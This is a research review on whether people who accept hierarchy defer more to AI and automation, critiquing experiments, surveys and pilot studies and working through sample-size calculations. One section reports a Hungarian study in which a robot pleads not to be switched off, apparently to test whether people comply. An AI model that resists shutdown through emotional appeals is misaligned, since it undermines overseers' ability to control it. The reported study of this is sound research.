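In *Exploring the role of AI algorithmic agents*, Fan and Liu (2022) claim a result opposite to the hypothesis, based on a set of experiments about how much an algorithm should decide for consumers. Participants on a Chinese research platform read about an algorithm with low, medium or high autonomy, which the researchers called the "pure executor", the "co-assistant" and the "dictatorial substitute". Participants then rated the quality of the resulting purchase decision and their satisfaction with it on a seven-point scale.

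| Setting | Participants | Low autonomy | Middle autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News platform | 160 | 4.25 | 5.63 | 4.58 |
| Home robot | 170 | 4.25 | 5.51 | 5.21 |
| Shopping guide | 180 | 2.98 | 5.59 | 5.06 |

People preferred the assistant every time. The third experiment also examined power distance, and Fan and Liu conclude that people high in power distance respond less favourably as an algorithm gains autonomy. They argue that these people have a strong sense of status and like to decide for themselves, so an algorithm that takes over makes them feel less capable. They describe people low in power distance as cooperative, forgiving and appreciative of the convenience.

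Fan and Liu's finding is about holding power, which is different from accepting that others hold it. They did not measure anyone's acceptance of hierarchy. They asked participants to imagine being either a manager or an employee, and labelled the managers "high power distance" and the employees "low". They checked that this had worked with a questionnaire about one's sense of power. In a pretest, the imagined managers scored 6.02 on it and the imagined employees 2.53.

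A person can easily feel powerful without having high power distance, and vice versa. A company founder who wants her staff to argue with her feels powerful but has low power distance, while a junior clerk who thinks nobody should question the boss has high power distance but feels powerless. The hypothesis about AI is mainly about people like the clerk, whereas Fan and Liu's result, if it holds, is about people like the founder. Lanz and colleagues measured the tendency to comply without dissent, which is much closer to the clerk's attitude.

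The result is also less certain than the conclusion suggests. It holds for self-efficacy, people's confidence in their own ability. Each extra point of autonomy that participants perceived in the algorithm was associated with about 0.29 points more self-efficacy among those who felt relatively powerless and about 0.09 points less among those who felt relatively powerful, though the second figure is not clearly different from zero.

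For the purchase ratings, Fan and Liu's tables conflict. In one regression, the interaction between autonomy and "power distance" is 0 and explains no additional variation. In a later regression that controls for self-efficacy, the interaction is −0.060, but its t-statistic is positive. The two must have the same sign, so one is a misprint. If the coefficient is +0.060, it almost exactly cancels the indirect effect of −0.058 through self-efficacy, which would explain the 0 in the first regression. Feeling powerful would then have made no overall difference to how people rated their purchases.

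A more recent paper, *Feeling powerful and less emotional* (Ren and Hu, 2026), uses nearly the same role-play under a more accurate name and finds that playing the more powerful role makes people *more* willing to use AI. In the study, 229 people in China wrote about being either the owner of a company or an employee, then rated their preference for an AI or human doctor for a skin cancer screening, from 1 (AI) to 8 (human). The imagined owners averaged 4.89 and the imagined employees 5.89, so the owners were less reluctant to see the AI.

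In a second experiment, 600 people read the same text, except that half were addressed with the respectful Chinese form of "you" and half with the ordinary form. The respectful form raised ratings of the AI doctor from 6.13 to 6.59 on a nine-point scale but made no difference to ratings of the human doctor. A third experiment, with 365 people, returned to the role-play. People who imagined being owners were more accepting of an AI dating consultant than those who imagined being employees (6.01 against 5.11), but the two groups were equally accepting of an AI financial adviser.

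Ren and Hu argue that people dislike AI for emotional reasons and that feeling powerful makes them rely less on emotion. They did not measure reliance on emotion in the main experiments, but inferred it from the difference between dating and finance. In their second experiment, the respectful wording hardly changed how powerful people felt (3.68 against 3.46, p = 0.052), so a simpler explanation is that people may just have liked the AI's politeness.

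The two projects' results may differ because their AIs had different roles. Ren and Hu's AI doctors and advisers served a customer, while Fan and Liu's most autonomous algorithm decided in the customer's place. Someone who feels like a boss might be happier with an AI that works for them than with one that replaces them. This would fit the idea that reactions depend on whether people see the AI as above or below them, but neither project measured this perception.

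Neither result supports or contradicts the power distance hypothesis. But they show that a proper test should measure both traits, because a manager and a junior employee who accept hierarchy equally may still react differently to the same AI.

### How many participants a test needs

Even a study with the right measures would need far more people than these studies had. Researchers usually want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. This requires the effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin that gives an 80 per cent chance of crossing it.

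The simplest case is whether an expert label changes compliance at all. Let $d$ be the difference between the labelled and unlabelled groups, measured in standard deviations. With $n$ people in each group, the standard error is $\sqrt{2/n}$, so

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2}$$

For an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, this gives about 98 people in each group, or 196 in all.

The hypothesis is about an interaction, which requires four groups: labelled and unlabelled, each at lower and higher power distance. If $\delta$ is the amount by which the label's effect is larger in the higher group, its standard error is $\sqrt{4/n}$, where $n$ is now the number of people in each of the four groups. The total is

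$$N = 4n = \frac{16 \times 2.8^2}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting an interaction of 0.4 takes about 785 people in total, four times as many as detecting a simple effect of the same size. Halving the interaction to 0.2 quadruples the required sample to about 3,140.

The smaller figure of 0.2 is more realistic. An interaction of 0.4 would mean, for example, that a label has no effect on people who reject hierarchy and an effect of 0.4 on those who accept it. In Yanit's experiments, a higher job title changed people's willingness to use an AI by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the effect averaged 0.25 and were twice as large among people who accept hierarchy as among those who reject it, it would be about 0.33 in the first group and 0.17 in the second. The interaction would be the difference, 0.17, and detecting it would take roughly 4,500 people.

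Rearranging the formula gives the smallest interaction that a study of a given size can reliably detect. The table treats each study as a balanced two-by-two design. The survey by Gupta and colleagues did not have this design, so its row shows the smallest interaction it could have reliably detected if half of the respondents had seen an official label.

| Study | Participants | Smallest interaction detectable with 80% power |
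|---|---|---|
| Fan and Liu, shopping guide, low against high autonomy | 119 | 1.03 |
| Ren and Hu, dating and finance | 365 | 0.59 |
| Gupta and colleagues, with an added label | 387 | 0.57 |
| Ren and Hu, respectful wording | 600 | 0.46 |

Fan and Liu calculated in advance that their first experiment needed 159 people to compare three levels of autonomy. But they then recruited 180 for the experiment with six groups, or about 30 per group. A two-by-two study with 180 people would detect a true interaction of 0.2 only about one time in ten.

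Ren and Hu's two interactions, calculated from their means and standard deviations, were each about 0.4. Both were significant but smaller than the studies could reliably detect. In a study of this size, an effect usually has to look large to reach significance, so published effects tend to be overestimates. Anyone repeating either experiment should plan for a smaller effect.

Of the individual-level experiments on authority described so far, only De Meulenaer and colleagues' study of health warnings had more than 785 participants, with 816. It used human spokespeople, and its interaction went against the prediction.

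Studies can use fewer participants if they analyze each person's full score for acceptance of hierarchy. The calculation assumes that researchers divide people into a higher and a lower group, which discards information about how far each person accepts hierarchy. If scores follow a bell curve and the label's effect rises steadily with them, using the full scores cuts the required number of participants by about a third, from 785 to 500 or from 3,140 to 2,000.

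Giving each person both labelled and unlabelled advice reduces the required sample further, because each person serves as their own comparison. If people's average compliance in the two conditions correlates at 0.5, the study needs only a quarter as many people as one in which each person sees a single condition, so about 785 could be enough to detect an interaction of 0.2. Schwanz and colleagues used this kind of design, in which everyone worked with each of two AIs and without AI, so their sample of 103 was less inadequate than it seems. But people who see the same system with and without an official label may guess what the experiment is about, and those most inclined to please an authority might then follow the labelled advice to please the researcher.

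## Do people in high power-distance countries follow AI more, and does official backing matter more there?

The power distance hypothesis can also apply to countries. One study found that government endorsement had a stronger effect in some cultures than in others, but it covered only seven countries and compared them by cultural tightness instead of power distance. Comparisons of how people use advice without official backing have found small differences between countries or none. Surveys find a link between respect for authority and trust in AI, but they measure attitudes rather than behavior, and countries differ in many other ways that could explain the link.

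### Government endorsement in seven countries

*Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making* (Cerar, Minbaeva and Nell, 2026) used vignettes (short descriptions of imaginary situations) to study how far 172 managers in seven countries would rely on an AI tool for strategic decisions. Managers in culturally tighter countries relied on AI more, and government endorsement of AI increased their reliance further.

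This is the closest anyone has come to testing official backing across cultures, but tightness is not the same as power distance. A tight culture has strong norms and punishes people who break them. Cerar and colleagues describe people in such cultures as internalising "hierarchically defined norms and rules", and Copenhagen Business School's summary of the study, *Why do managers across countries differ in their reliance on AI?*, also mentions rules, hierarchies and norms together. But a society can be strict about any norm, including a norm of equality. In a 2011 comparison of 33 nations by the psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues, Norway was tighter than average and Ukraine was the loosest of all, yet Ukraine scores 92 on Hofstede's power-distance index and Norway only 31.

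Power distance and tightness also suggest different reasons for following an endorsed AI. If the cause is power distance, managers comply because the government ranks above them. If the cause is tightness, they comply because they take the endorsement as a sign of what people in their position are expected to do, and they would be blamed for doing something else. In that case, news that most of their competitors use the same tool might have just as much effect, even though competitors don't rank above them. An experiment could therefore separate the two explanations by comparing a government's endorsement with evidence that other managers use the AI.

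The small number of countries is a bigger problem. Questioning more managers in the same seven countries makes each country's average more precise, but it doesn't provide any more countries to compare. To test a correlation $r$ across $n$ countries, researchers calculate

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

With seven countries, $t$ must exceed 2.571 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Solving for $r$ gives

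$$r = \frac{2.571}{\sqrt{2.571^2 + 5}} \approx 0.75$$

| Number of countries | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 47 | 0.29 |

A study of seven countries would detect a true correlation of 0.5 between a cultural trait and reliance on AI only about one time in five, even though 0.5 is large for social science. Any correlation it detected would have to be estimated at 0.75 or more, which overstates the true value.

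The same limit applies to endorsement. Even if researchers measured its effect perfectly within each country, they would have only seven effects to compare with seven tightness scores. An analysis that treats the 172 managers as independent evidence about culture will look more precise than it is, because managers in one country share its economy, laws and experience with AI as well as its norms.

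Research on human supervisors gives some reason to expect official framing of AI to work better where power distance is high. Cho, Wasti and colleagues used in-depth interviews to compare India with the Netherlands in *Formal versus informal supervisor socio-emotional support behaviours and employee trust*. The supervisor behaviours that built trust in India were more formal, status-conscious and imposing, while Dutch supervisors acted more like friends or equals. A ministry's endorsement of an AI system is formal in a similar way, but it doesn't provide the socio-emotional support that the study examined.

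However, Europeans' wish for government involvement in AI doesn't follow power distance closely. In the survey *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), 76 per cent of respondents said national laws guaranteeing ethical standards were important for increasing trust in AI. The figure was highest in Romania (90 per cent) and Germany (82 per cent), which score 90 and 35 respectively on Hofstede's power distance index. Wanting a government to regulate AI is also different from following an AI that the government recommends, and people may want laws because they don't trust the systems.

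### Human and AI experts in India and the OECD

*From OECD to India* (Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues, 2023) compared how people acted on advice in two groups: 351 people from OECD countries, mostly in Europe, and 302 people from India, where power distance is higher. Participants played the operator of a drone system on either a rescue mission or a defence against terrorists. They had 30 seconds to choose among three options. An expert either recommended an option or made a decision that the participant could overrule. Each participant worked once with a human expert and once with an AI.

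Each group followed the AI as much as the human, to within about one percentage point. But OECD participants rated the AI as about half a point more capable than the human, while Indian participants, if anything, rated the human as more capable. Researchers who had only asked about trust might have concluded that Indians were less likely to take an AI's advice.

The experiment was not a sensitive test of influence, though. Half of the time the experts recommended the option most likely to succeed, and the other half they recommended the option with the greatest expected benefit. They never recommended a poor option, so someone who ignored them and avoided poor options would have agreed with them about half of the time. The published coefficients imply that both groups chose the recommended option in roughly 54 per cent of decisions. The advice may have had little influence on anyone, in which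 case its influence could hardly have differed between cultures.

Indian participants also held the AI more responsible for the outcome, by 1.9 points on a seven-point scale. They seem to have treated it more as an agent that could be blamed, but they followed it no more than the OECD participants did. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people in a collectivist culture spread responsibility among everyone involved, perhaps including the machine.

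The Indian and OECD participants differed in more than culture. The Indians were ten years older on average (35 against 25), 24 per cent were women compared with 58 per cent of the OECD participants, and 81 per cent had studied mathematics compared with 36 per cent. They also came from a different recruitment website. Any of these differences could have hidden a cultural one. Neither expert had a rank or an institution behind them, so the experiment can't show whether official backing matters more in India.

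### Advice in China and Germany

Comparisons between countries can also mislead when the task is harder in one of them. In 2012 Hugo Mercier and colleagues found that Japanese students followed advice more than French students and were more likely to adopt it completely. Schultze and Chen (2025) point out in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* that some of the questions relied on Western general knowledge, such as when the Empire State Building was finished, and that the Japanese students' first estimates were much less accurate. This gave them good reason to adopt the advice, apart from any deference.

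Schultze and Chen asked 149 German and 142 Chinese students to estimate the annual rainfall in 12 unnamed regions from three or six imperfect measurements, a task that needs only secondary-school mathematics. The students then saw an estimate from a colleague who had three or six measurements of the same regions, and gave a final answer. They knew that the colleague was fictional and that a computer produced the estimates to match what a typical participant would say, so the adviser was neither a real person nor an AI presented as skilled in its own right.

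The Chinese students gave the advice an average weight of 0.44 and the German students 0.37. The colleague had as much information as the students overall, so the ideal average was 0.50. The Chinese students were more receptive to the advice but still gave it slightly too little weight.

The two groups also used the advice differently. The Chinese students most often averaged their own estimate with the colleague's, while the Germans most often ignored the colleague. Averaging is a way of weighing advice, so it is poor evidence that anyone took the advice as a directive.

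One result fits deference a little better. When the colleague had six measurements instead of three, the ideal weight on the colleague's advice rose by about 17 percentage points, but the Germans raised theirs by 9 points and the Chinese by only 5. People who defer to an adviser would pay less attention to the quality of the advice. So would people who like to average their own estimate with the adviser's, and this explanation is more likely given the Chinese students' averaging.

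Schultze and Chen chose the two countries because China is more collectivist, and they interpret the averaging as a preference for compromise. They acknowledge that Germany also scores higher on uncertainty avoidance, so German students may have ignored a conflicting opinion to avoid ambiguity. Power distance is very unlikely to have made students defer to the colleague, who had no higher status than they did. It could have led Chinese students to average more if they felt they should put in more effort for the experimenter, because averaging takes more work than repeating one's first answer. Schultze and Chen think this is unlikely because the task was short and they paid bonuses for accuracy.

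The difference of 7 points between the countries is also small compared with the differences between tasks. The average weight of advice ranges from less than 0.20 to almost 0.80 in published experiments with German participants, and from 0.24 to 0.65 in those with Chinese participants. A researcher who compared one Chinese study with one German study could therefore find greater use of advice in either country, depending on the pair chosen. This may be why a 2023 meta-analysis found no significant relation between a country's individualism and its people's use of advice.

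### Respect for authority and trust in AI

The clearest claim that power distance increases trust in AI comes from a talk at Peking University's HSBC Business School, *A Machine Learning Model for Understanding Trust in AI* (2024). The research began with a deep learning model that predicted each country's average trust in AI from 554 values held by 153,828 people. Its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the actual figures. In an analysis of the model, respect for authority contributed most to the predictions, and more respect for authority went with more trust in AI. Four further studies, some of them experiments, also linked power distance to greater trust in and support for AI.

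A model with 554 values and far fewer countries can fit almost any pattern, so the correlation of 0.88 is impressive only if the model predicted countries it was not trained on. Even if trust in AI had nothing to do with values, about 28 of the 554 would correlate significantly with it by chance. The four further studies matter more than the model because they tested a single idea chosen in advance. But they too measured trust and support, not whether people follow advice.

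The abstract also describes a pattern that fits the hypothesis badly. Japan and South Korea are the least open to AI, the United States and Australia are in the middle, and China is the most open of all major economies. Yet Japan and South Korea both score higher on Hofstede's index than the two Western countries. The abstract mentions China as an exception among Asian countries but does not explain the results for Japan and South Korea.

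| Country | Hofstede's power distance index | Openness to AI or trust in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | 80 | Highest |
| South Korea | 60 | Lowest |
| Japan | 54 | Lowest |
| United States | 40 | Moderate |
| Australia | 36 | Moderate |

If we score the three levels as 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between power distance and openness is 0.34 across all five countries and −0.97 without China. This scoring is crude, but it shows how easily including or excluding one country can change the result when there are so few.

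Japan may be less of an exception if respect for authority is what matters. In the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, very few Japanese respondents say that greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Hofstede's index reflects what employees said about their managers decades ago. A country could rank high on one measure and low on the other, so a study linking AI to respect for authority doesn't necessarily support a link with Hofstede's scores.

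### Wealth, individualism and experience with AI

A link between countries' power distance and their use of AI could be due to something else that correlates with power distance. The most obvious candidate is individualism, which had a correlation of about −0.7 with power distance in Hofstede's IBM data. Schultze and Chen describe a comparison of Egyptians and Americans in which the Egyptians said they gave advice less directly when they and the other person differed in status. The researcher attributed this to collectivism, but power distance would explain it just as well.

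National income is another possible explanation, because richer countries tend to have lower power distance. Researchers can control for income and individualism, but in a small sample each control noticeably raises the correlation needed for significance. With seven countries, adding both controls raises it from 0.75 to 0.88.

In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) used a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries and found that people in less democratic countries accept AI more. The correlation between democracy and acceptance was about −0.70. Even a correlation that strong would not have been significant in a sample of seven countries.

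Kiss and Rosa-García offer three possible explanations. People used to opaque decisions may ask for fewer explanations from AI, may have learned to defer to authority, or may defend the institutions they live under and become more tolerant of opacity in general. The deference explanation is close to power distance, but all three predict the same national averages, and Kiss and Rosa-García did not include a measure of power distance.

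They did examine how much of the relation was due to other differences between countries. The table shows how much each outcome changes with each extra point on a 0-to-10 democracy index. "Population and income" covers age, gender, education and national income per person. "AI literacy" covers knowledge of AI, confidence in using it and whether people have had any training.

| Controls | Acceptance of AI | Trust in AI |
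|---|---|---|
| None | −0.133 | −0.179 |
| Population and income | −0.066 | −0.093 |
| AI literacy | −0.034 | −0.051 |
| All of these | −0.046 | −0.044 (not significant) |

Controlling for AI literacy removes about three quarters of the relation between political institutions and acceptance. Much of the apparent effect of political institutions may therefore come from differences in experience with AI, and the same could be true of an apparent effect of power distance. But culture could also affect literacy. If people in a hierarchical country adopt AI because their employers or government promote it, they will learn more about it, and controlling for literacy will remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

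Recruitment may add to the problem. Kiss and Rosa-García warn that national online panels may select different kinds of people in different countries. Where fewer people have internet access, panel members are likely to be more educated, urban and comfortable with technology than the population as a whole.

### Whether people use scales in the same way

A habit of choosing high numbers can also distort comparisons between countries. Schultze and Chen found no difference between Chinese and German students in how much their confidence rose after advice, but they hesitate to interpret this because earlier research suggests that people in many Asian countries, though not Japan, make more extreme confidence judgments than Westerners. A one-point rise in confidence may therefore mean something different in each group.

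Translation can also make a question stronger or weaker. Schultze and Chen translated their materials from German into English and then into Chinese. They consider a misunderstanding very unlikely because the instructions were short and the task was simple. A questionnaire about whether one should "obey" or "respect" a superior is easier to distort in translation, since the nearest word in another language may sound harsher or more polite.

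If everyone in one country tends to answer survey questions a point higher, comparisons within that country will still be sound, but its average will be a point too high when compared with another country's. Before comparing averages, researchers therefore need to check for scalar invariance, which means that people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers in both countries.

This could explain some of the results from India. Indian participants rated the AI, its programmer and its seller as more responsible than OECD participants did, and also reported more affinity for technology. It can't explain all of them, because the two groups rated their own responsibility about equally and the Indian participants rated the AI's capability lower. Recording whether people followed the advice avoids the problem, as long as the choices mean the same thing in both places.

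### From countries to people

Even a sound comparison between countries would not show that people who accept hierarchy follow AI more, because a pattern in group averages may not hold for individuals. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. In the sociologist W. S. Robinson's standard example from 1950, American states with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy rates, yet foreign-born people were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the United States. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where most other people could read.

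The same reversal could happen with AI. In this invented example, 20 per cent of people in country A accept hierarchy, compared with 80 per cent in country B.

| Weight of advice (invented figures) | People who accept hierarchy | People who reject it | National average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Country B | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Country B has higher power distance, and its people follow AI more. Yet within both countries, people who accept hierarchy follow AI less than others do. Something else about country B raises the weight everyone there gives AI advice by 0.26. Perhaps its AI systems are better, or its employers punish people who ignore AI advice.

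Conversely, national culture could still have an effect even if researchers found no relation between individuals' attitudes and their use of AI within any country. To distinguish the two effects, researchers have to measure individuals in many countries and estimate the relation within countries separately from the relation between them.

### Criticisms of Hofstede's scores

Comparisons that use Hofstede's index also depend on whether its scores are valid. In 2002 the management scholar Brendan McSweeney argued that employees of one company, IBM, can't represent a nation, and that some of the samples were tiny. In Pakistan, for example, IBM surveyed 37 employees in the first round and 70 in the second.

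Hofstede replied that he needed matched samples, not representative ones. He argued that employees doing similar jobs for the same company differ mainly in nationality, so differences between their answers reveal differences between nations. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, though a sample of 37 is still small. It is less helpful for predicting how citizens will treat a government chatbot, because IBM's employees may have differed from other people in their country, and by more in some countries than in others. McSweeney also objected that Hofstede's argument assumes what he was trying to prove, that each nation has one culture that would show up in any group of its people.

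Another objection is that a single national score ignores differences between regions, classes and ethnic groups. Hofstede agreed that nations are not the best units for studying culture, but said they are usually the only ones available and are better than nothing. That may be true for broad comparisons, but it is a weak reason to rely on one score for a country as varied as India.

The data are also old, since IBM collected most of the answers between 1967 and 1973. Hofstede maintained that cultures change slowly and tend to change together, so countries keep their relative positions. A 2015 study by Sjoerd Beugelsdijk, Robbert Maseland and André van Hoorn largely supports him. They found lower power distance in the more recent generation, but little change in how countries compared with each other. The ranking of countries therefore seems more trustworthy than their scores.

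The IBM survey did not cover mainland China or Romania, so China's power-distance score of 80 and Romania's of 90 come from later work. China's score is especially important for research on AI because China is the usual example of a country that has both high power distance and high trust in AI.

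## Who overrides a machine that is wrong?

People who weigh a machine's advice and people who defer to it behave alike when the machine is right. The drone experiment comparing India with OECD countries couldn't distinguish between them because its experts never recommended a poor option.

Overriding a machine means acting against its recommendation when one has the power to do so. When the machine makes a mistake that people could detect, only those who weigh its advice have a reason to override it. Override is therefore a stricter test of deference than compliance, provided that the person could have known better and was free to act on it. For example, a warehouse worker isn't free to override a handheld scanner that accepts only the assigned shelf.

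Researchers also need to record how people respond to correct recommendations. Suppose one person overrides 60 per cent of a system's wrong recommendations and 60 per cent of its right ones, while another overrides 40 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. The first person catches more errors, but only by rejecting advice indiscriminately, while the second is distinguishing wrong advice from right.

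### Missing an error and following it anyway

People can follow a wrong recommendation because they missed the error, or because they noticed it and went along with it anyway:

$$P(\text{follow}) = P(\text{miss}) + P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{follow after noticing})$$

Failing to notice a machine's error is poor evidence of deference. The person may be tired or distracted, or may have stopped checking a machine that is nearly always right, which can be a reasonable use of time. Acceptance of hierarchy could still play a part, since some people may feel that checking a superior's work is not their place. But because missed errors have so many other causes, following the machine after noticing its error is much better evidence of deference.

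*What If It Is Wrong* (Karli, Cao and Huang, 2023) came close to measuring this. People in the United States cooked two pretend recipes with a robot arm that handed them the ingredients. Once in each recipe, the robot delivered the wrong one, a mushroom instead of sausage or zucchini instead of spinach. For some participants, the robot acted as a supervisor and talked them through each step. For the others, it acted as a subordinate, said it was still learning and needed supervision, and waited for them to ask for each item.

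Participants cooked with the wrong ingredient in 9 of 30 trials with the supervisor robot and in none of 35 with the subordinate robot. Four of the nine people who did so had not noticed the mistake, but the other five had. One of those five asked "what if it is wrong", double-checked the recipe, and still put the mushroom in the pot.

Eight of the nine cases came in the first recipe, which 15 people cooked with the supervisor robot. Three of the eight had missed the error and five had noticed it. If everyone who did not cook the wrong ingredient had also noticed, the formula gives

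$$\frac{3}{15} + \frac{12}{15} \times \frac{5}{12} = \frac{8}{15}$$

About 42 per cent of those who noticed the mistake followed the robot anyway. Only 12 people noticed it, so the true figure could be between about 15 and 72 per cent.

Trust doesn't obviously explain why participants responded differently to the two robots. After the first recipe, they rated their trust in the supervisor at 63 out of 100 on average and in the subordinate at 58, a gap that could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. The robot's role seems to have affected participants' behavior more clearly than their opinion of the robot.

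The robot's role came with other differences, though. Karli and colleagues acknowledge that people may have taken the supervisor for an expert that knew something they did not. Participants with the subordinate robot had also just asked for the correct ingredient by name, which must have made the wrong one easier to notice and more foolish to use. The supervisor told participants to add *sausage* but handed them mushroom, so anyone who added the mushroom was disobeying its spoken instruction. Some people may simply have wanted to finish, since the other ingredients were out of reach and no real meal was at stake.

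The analysis also left out five people who had worked with the supervisor robot but did not see it as in charge. Excluding them makes sense for studying how people respond to a superior, but it removes the cases in which presenting the robot as a supervisor did not work. If none of the five followed the robot after noticing its error, including them would lower the share who did so at some point from a third to a quarter.

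People talked back more to the supervisor robot, perhaps because it had been talking to them, but they also obeyed it more. Among participants who visibly reacted to the error, 12 of 19 reactions to the supervisor were spoken, compared with 2 of 28 to the subordinate. Counting objections would have wrongly suggested that the supervisor met more resistance.

In the second recipe, the robot admitted its mistake after three seconds, and only one person, who had not noticed the error, cooked with the wrong ingredient. Karli and colleagues suggest that a prompt admission resolves people's doubts before they act. But this recipe always came second, so everyone had already seen the robot make a mistake, and that experience could have had the same effect.

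### A robot that asks to stay on

*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) describes a Hungarian experiment with a small humanoid robot that had no authority over anyone. The experimenter told 106 students to guide the robot across a board of tiles and then switch it off. When they reached for the button, it said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

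Thirty-three per cent of them did not switch it off. The count seems to include people who told the experimenter they did not know what to do, so not all of them had firmly sided with the robot.

Some students had directed the robot as its superior, others had worked with it as an equal, with student and robot guiding each other, and a third group had only talked to it. The share who granted the request did not differ significantly between the groups. But with about 35 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 30 percentage points or more.

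Position did affect response time. Students who had been the robot's superior refused faster and agreed more slowly. Őrsi and colleagues had expected superiors to refuse more often, and treat the timing as partial support. It fits the idea that people find a machine easier to dismiss when they see it as a subordinate, but response time is a much weaker measure than the decision itself.

The 33 per cent are not evidence of deference to a machine's authority, because the robot appealed to sympathy. People with positive attitudes to robots were more likely to give in, as were those who felt tense about the request. Only the experimenter gave orders, and the students who left the robot on disobeyed them. A student who accepts hierarchy might well have switched the robot off fastest, because the human in charge had said to. High power distance could therefore produce more overrides of the machine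 when a person and a machine give conflicting instructions.

### Pilots and automation in 12 countries

Aviation researchers were already asking in the 1990s whether national culture affects reliance on machines. Sherman et al. (1997), in *National Culture and Flight Deck Automation*, surveyed 5,879 airline pilots from 12 nations. Among those who flew automated aircraft, agreement with 11 statements about automation differed between nations by an average of 53 percentage points. The largest differences were in preference and enthusiasm for automation.

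In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues report that pilots from high power distance cultures were more positive about automation and more likely to use it "under all circumstances". Those circumstances would include times when a pilot should disengage it and fly by hand. Helmreich and his colleagues suggest that pilots in some cultures may see the computer as a "high status, electronic crewmember not to be questioned", and they warn that this is often inappropriate.

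This is a direct statement of the power distance hypothesis, made about pilots in the 1990s. But the evidence for it consists of attitudes, and nobody observed whether these pilots would disconnect an autopilot that was doing the wrong thing. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* notes that such research rests on the assumption that attitudes and behaviour are highly correlated. A pilot who says he always uses automation may still disconnect it as soon as the aircraft goes off course, and one who boasts of his hand-flying may not notice the deviation.

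### The captain and the autopilot

The same pilot may be unwilling to contradict both the captain and the autopilot, but these are separate kinds of deference. Helmreich and colleagues use one scale, the Command Scale, for whether juniors should question their superiors' decisions and what style of leadership pilots prefer, and another for how much pilots prefer and rely on automation.

Seventeen countries appear in both published rankings of pilots' scores, and the rank correlation between the two is strong, at about 0.76. However, almost all of that correlation comes from a divide between two groups of countries. Pilots in Cyprus, Malaysia, Mexico, Korea, Brazil, Taiwan and the Philippines scored higher on both scales than pilots in the other ten countries: Australia, New Zealand, South Africa, the United States and six countries in western Europe.

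| Countries compared | Rank correlation between the two scales |
|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.76 |
| The 7 with higher scores | −0.04 |
| The 10 with lower scores | 0.18 |

If deference to captains carried over to automation, countries that scored higher on deference to command should also have scored higher on automation within each group, but they hardly did. The Philippines ranked first of the 17 on command but only sixth on automation, while Switzerland ranked ninth on command and last on automation. With so few countries in each group, this doesn't rule out a relation, but any other difference between the two groups could explain the overall correlation equally well.

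Respect for written rules is one possible explanation for why pilots leave automation on. Helmreich and colleagues measured this respect separately, by asking whether every situation needs a written procedure and whether one should ever break an organisation's rules. Taiwan, Korea and the Philippines scored highest, while Britain, Ireland and the United States scored very low. If an airline's procedures call for automation, a pilot who believes in following procedures will leave it on whether or not he sees the computer as an authority.

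In a cockpit, deference to the autopilot can also be hard to distinguish from deference to the captain. If the captain has engaged the autopilot, a first officer who disconnects it is overriding the captain as well, while the captain can disconnect it without contradicting anyone. If pilots in high power distance countries defer to the autopilot itself, captains there should be slow to disconnect it too. If only the first officers are slow, they are probably deferring to the captain.

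A crew's apparent deference to a machine can partly be deference to a person. In 2013, an Asiana Airlines flight from Seoul came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and struck a seawall short of the runway. The pilot flying, a captain in training on that aircraft, had expected the automatic throttle to maintain the speed, without realizing that his own earlier inputs had left it in a mode that would not. The crew could still have abandoned the landing. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the official investigation found that the trainee and his instructor each believed the other had the authority to make that decision, and that the trainee's "deference to authority", in this case the instructor's, probably played some role in his failure to make it.

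Researchers could observe crews overriding automation during real flights. Helmreich's group has already placed observers on about 320 flights at three airlines to record threats, crew errors and how crews dealt with them. A similar study could record each time the automation did something the crew had not intended, whether anyone mentioned it, who intervened and how soon. However, it would need airlines from many countries, and serious automation errors may be too rare to compare. A flight simulator would be more practical because researchers could introduce the same error for every crew.

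### Officials who get advice from an algorithm

Public officials who use algorithms often have formal power to override them. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments in the Netherlands on whether people use that power. Participants had to make a decision about teachers. They saw a prediction of the teachers' performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it.

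This is close to the right test, because participants had information that should have made them doubt the recommendation. The first experiment, with 605 people, found no sign that they stuck to the algorithm's prediction more than to the expert's. The second, with 904, found the same, but people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

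That pattern, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, is hard to reconcile with deference. Someone who defers to a recommendation should follow it whoever it is about, but these participants seem to have questioned the advice only when it did not suit a prejudice.

The first two experiments tested members of the public. The third tested 1,345 civil servants, who again showed no special adherence to the algorithm, but this time showed no selective adherence either. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. If so, willingness to override an algorithm may depend as much on recent news as on lasting cultural values.

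People who adhere equally to an algorithm and an expert may have deferred to both or to neither. Equal adherence shows only that the machine got no more deference than the human, not whether people would have followed a source of no standing just as closely.

Police officers in the Netherlands also seem to be selective. *‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which officers used a realistic mock system for predictive policing. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. Such officers can correct a faulty system, but they may just as readily reject a sound recommendation that contradicts a mistaken hunch. An agency that counts only the errors officers override would miss these wrongly rejected recommendations.

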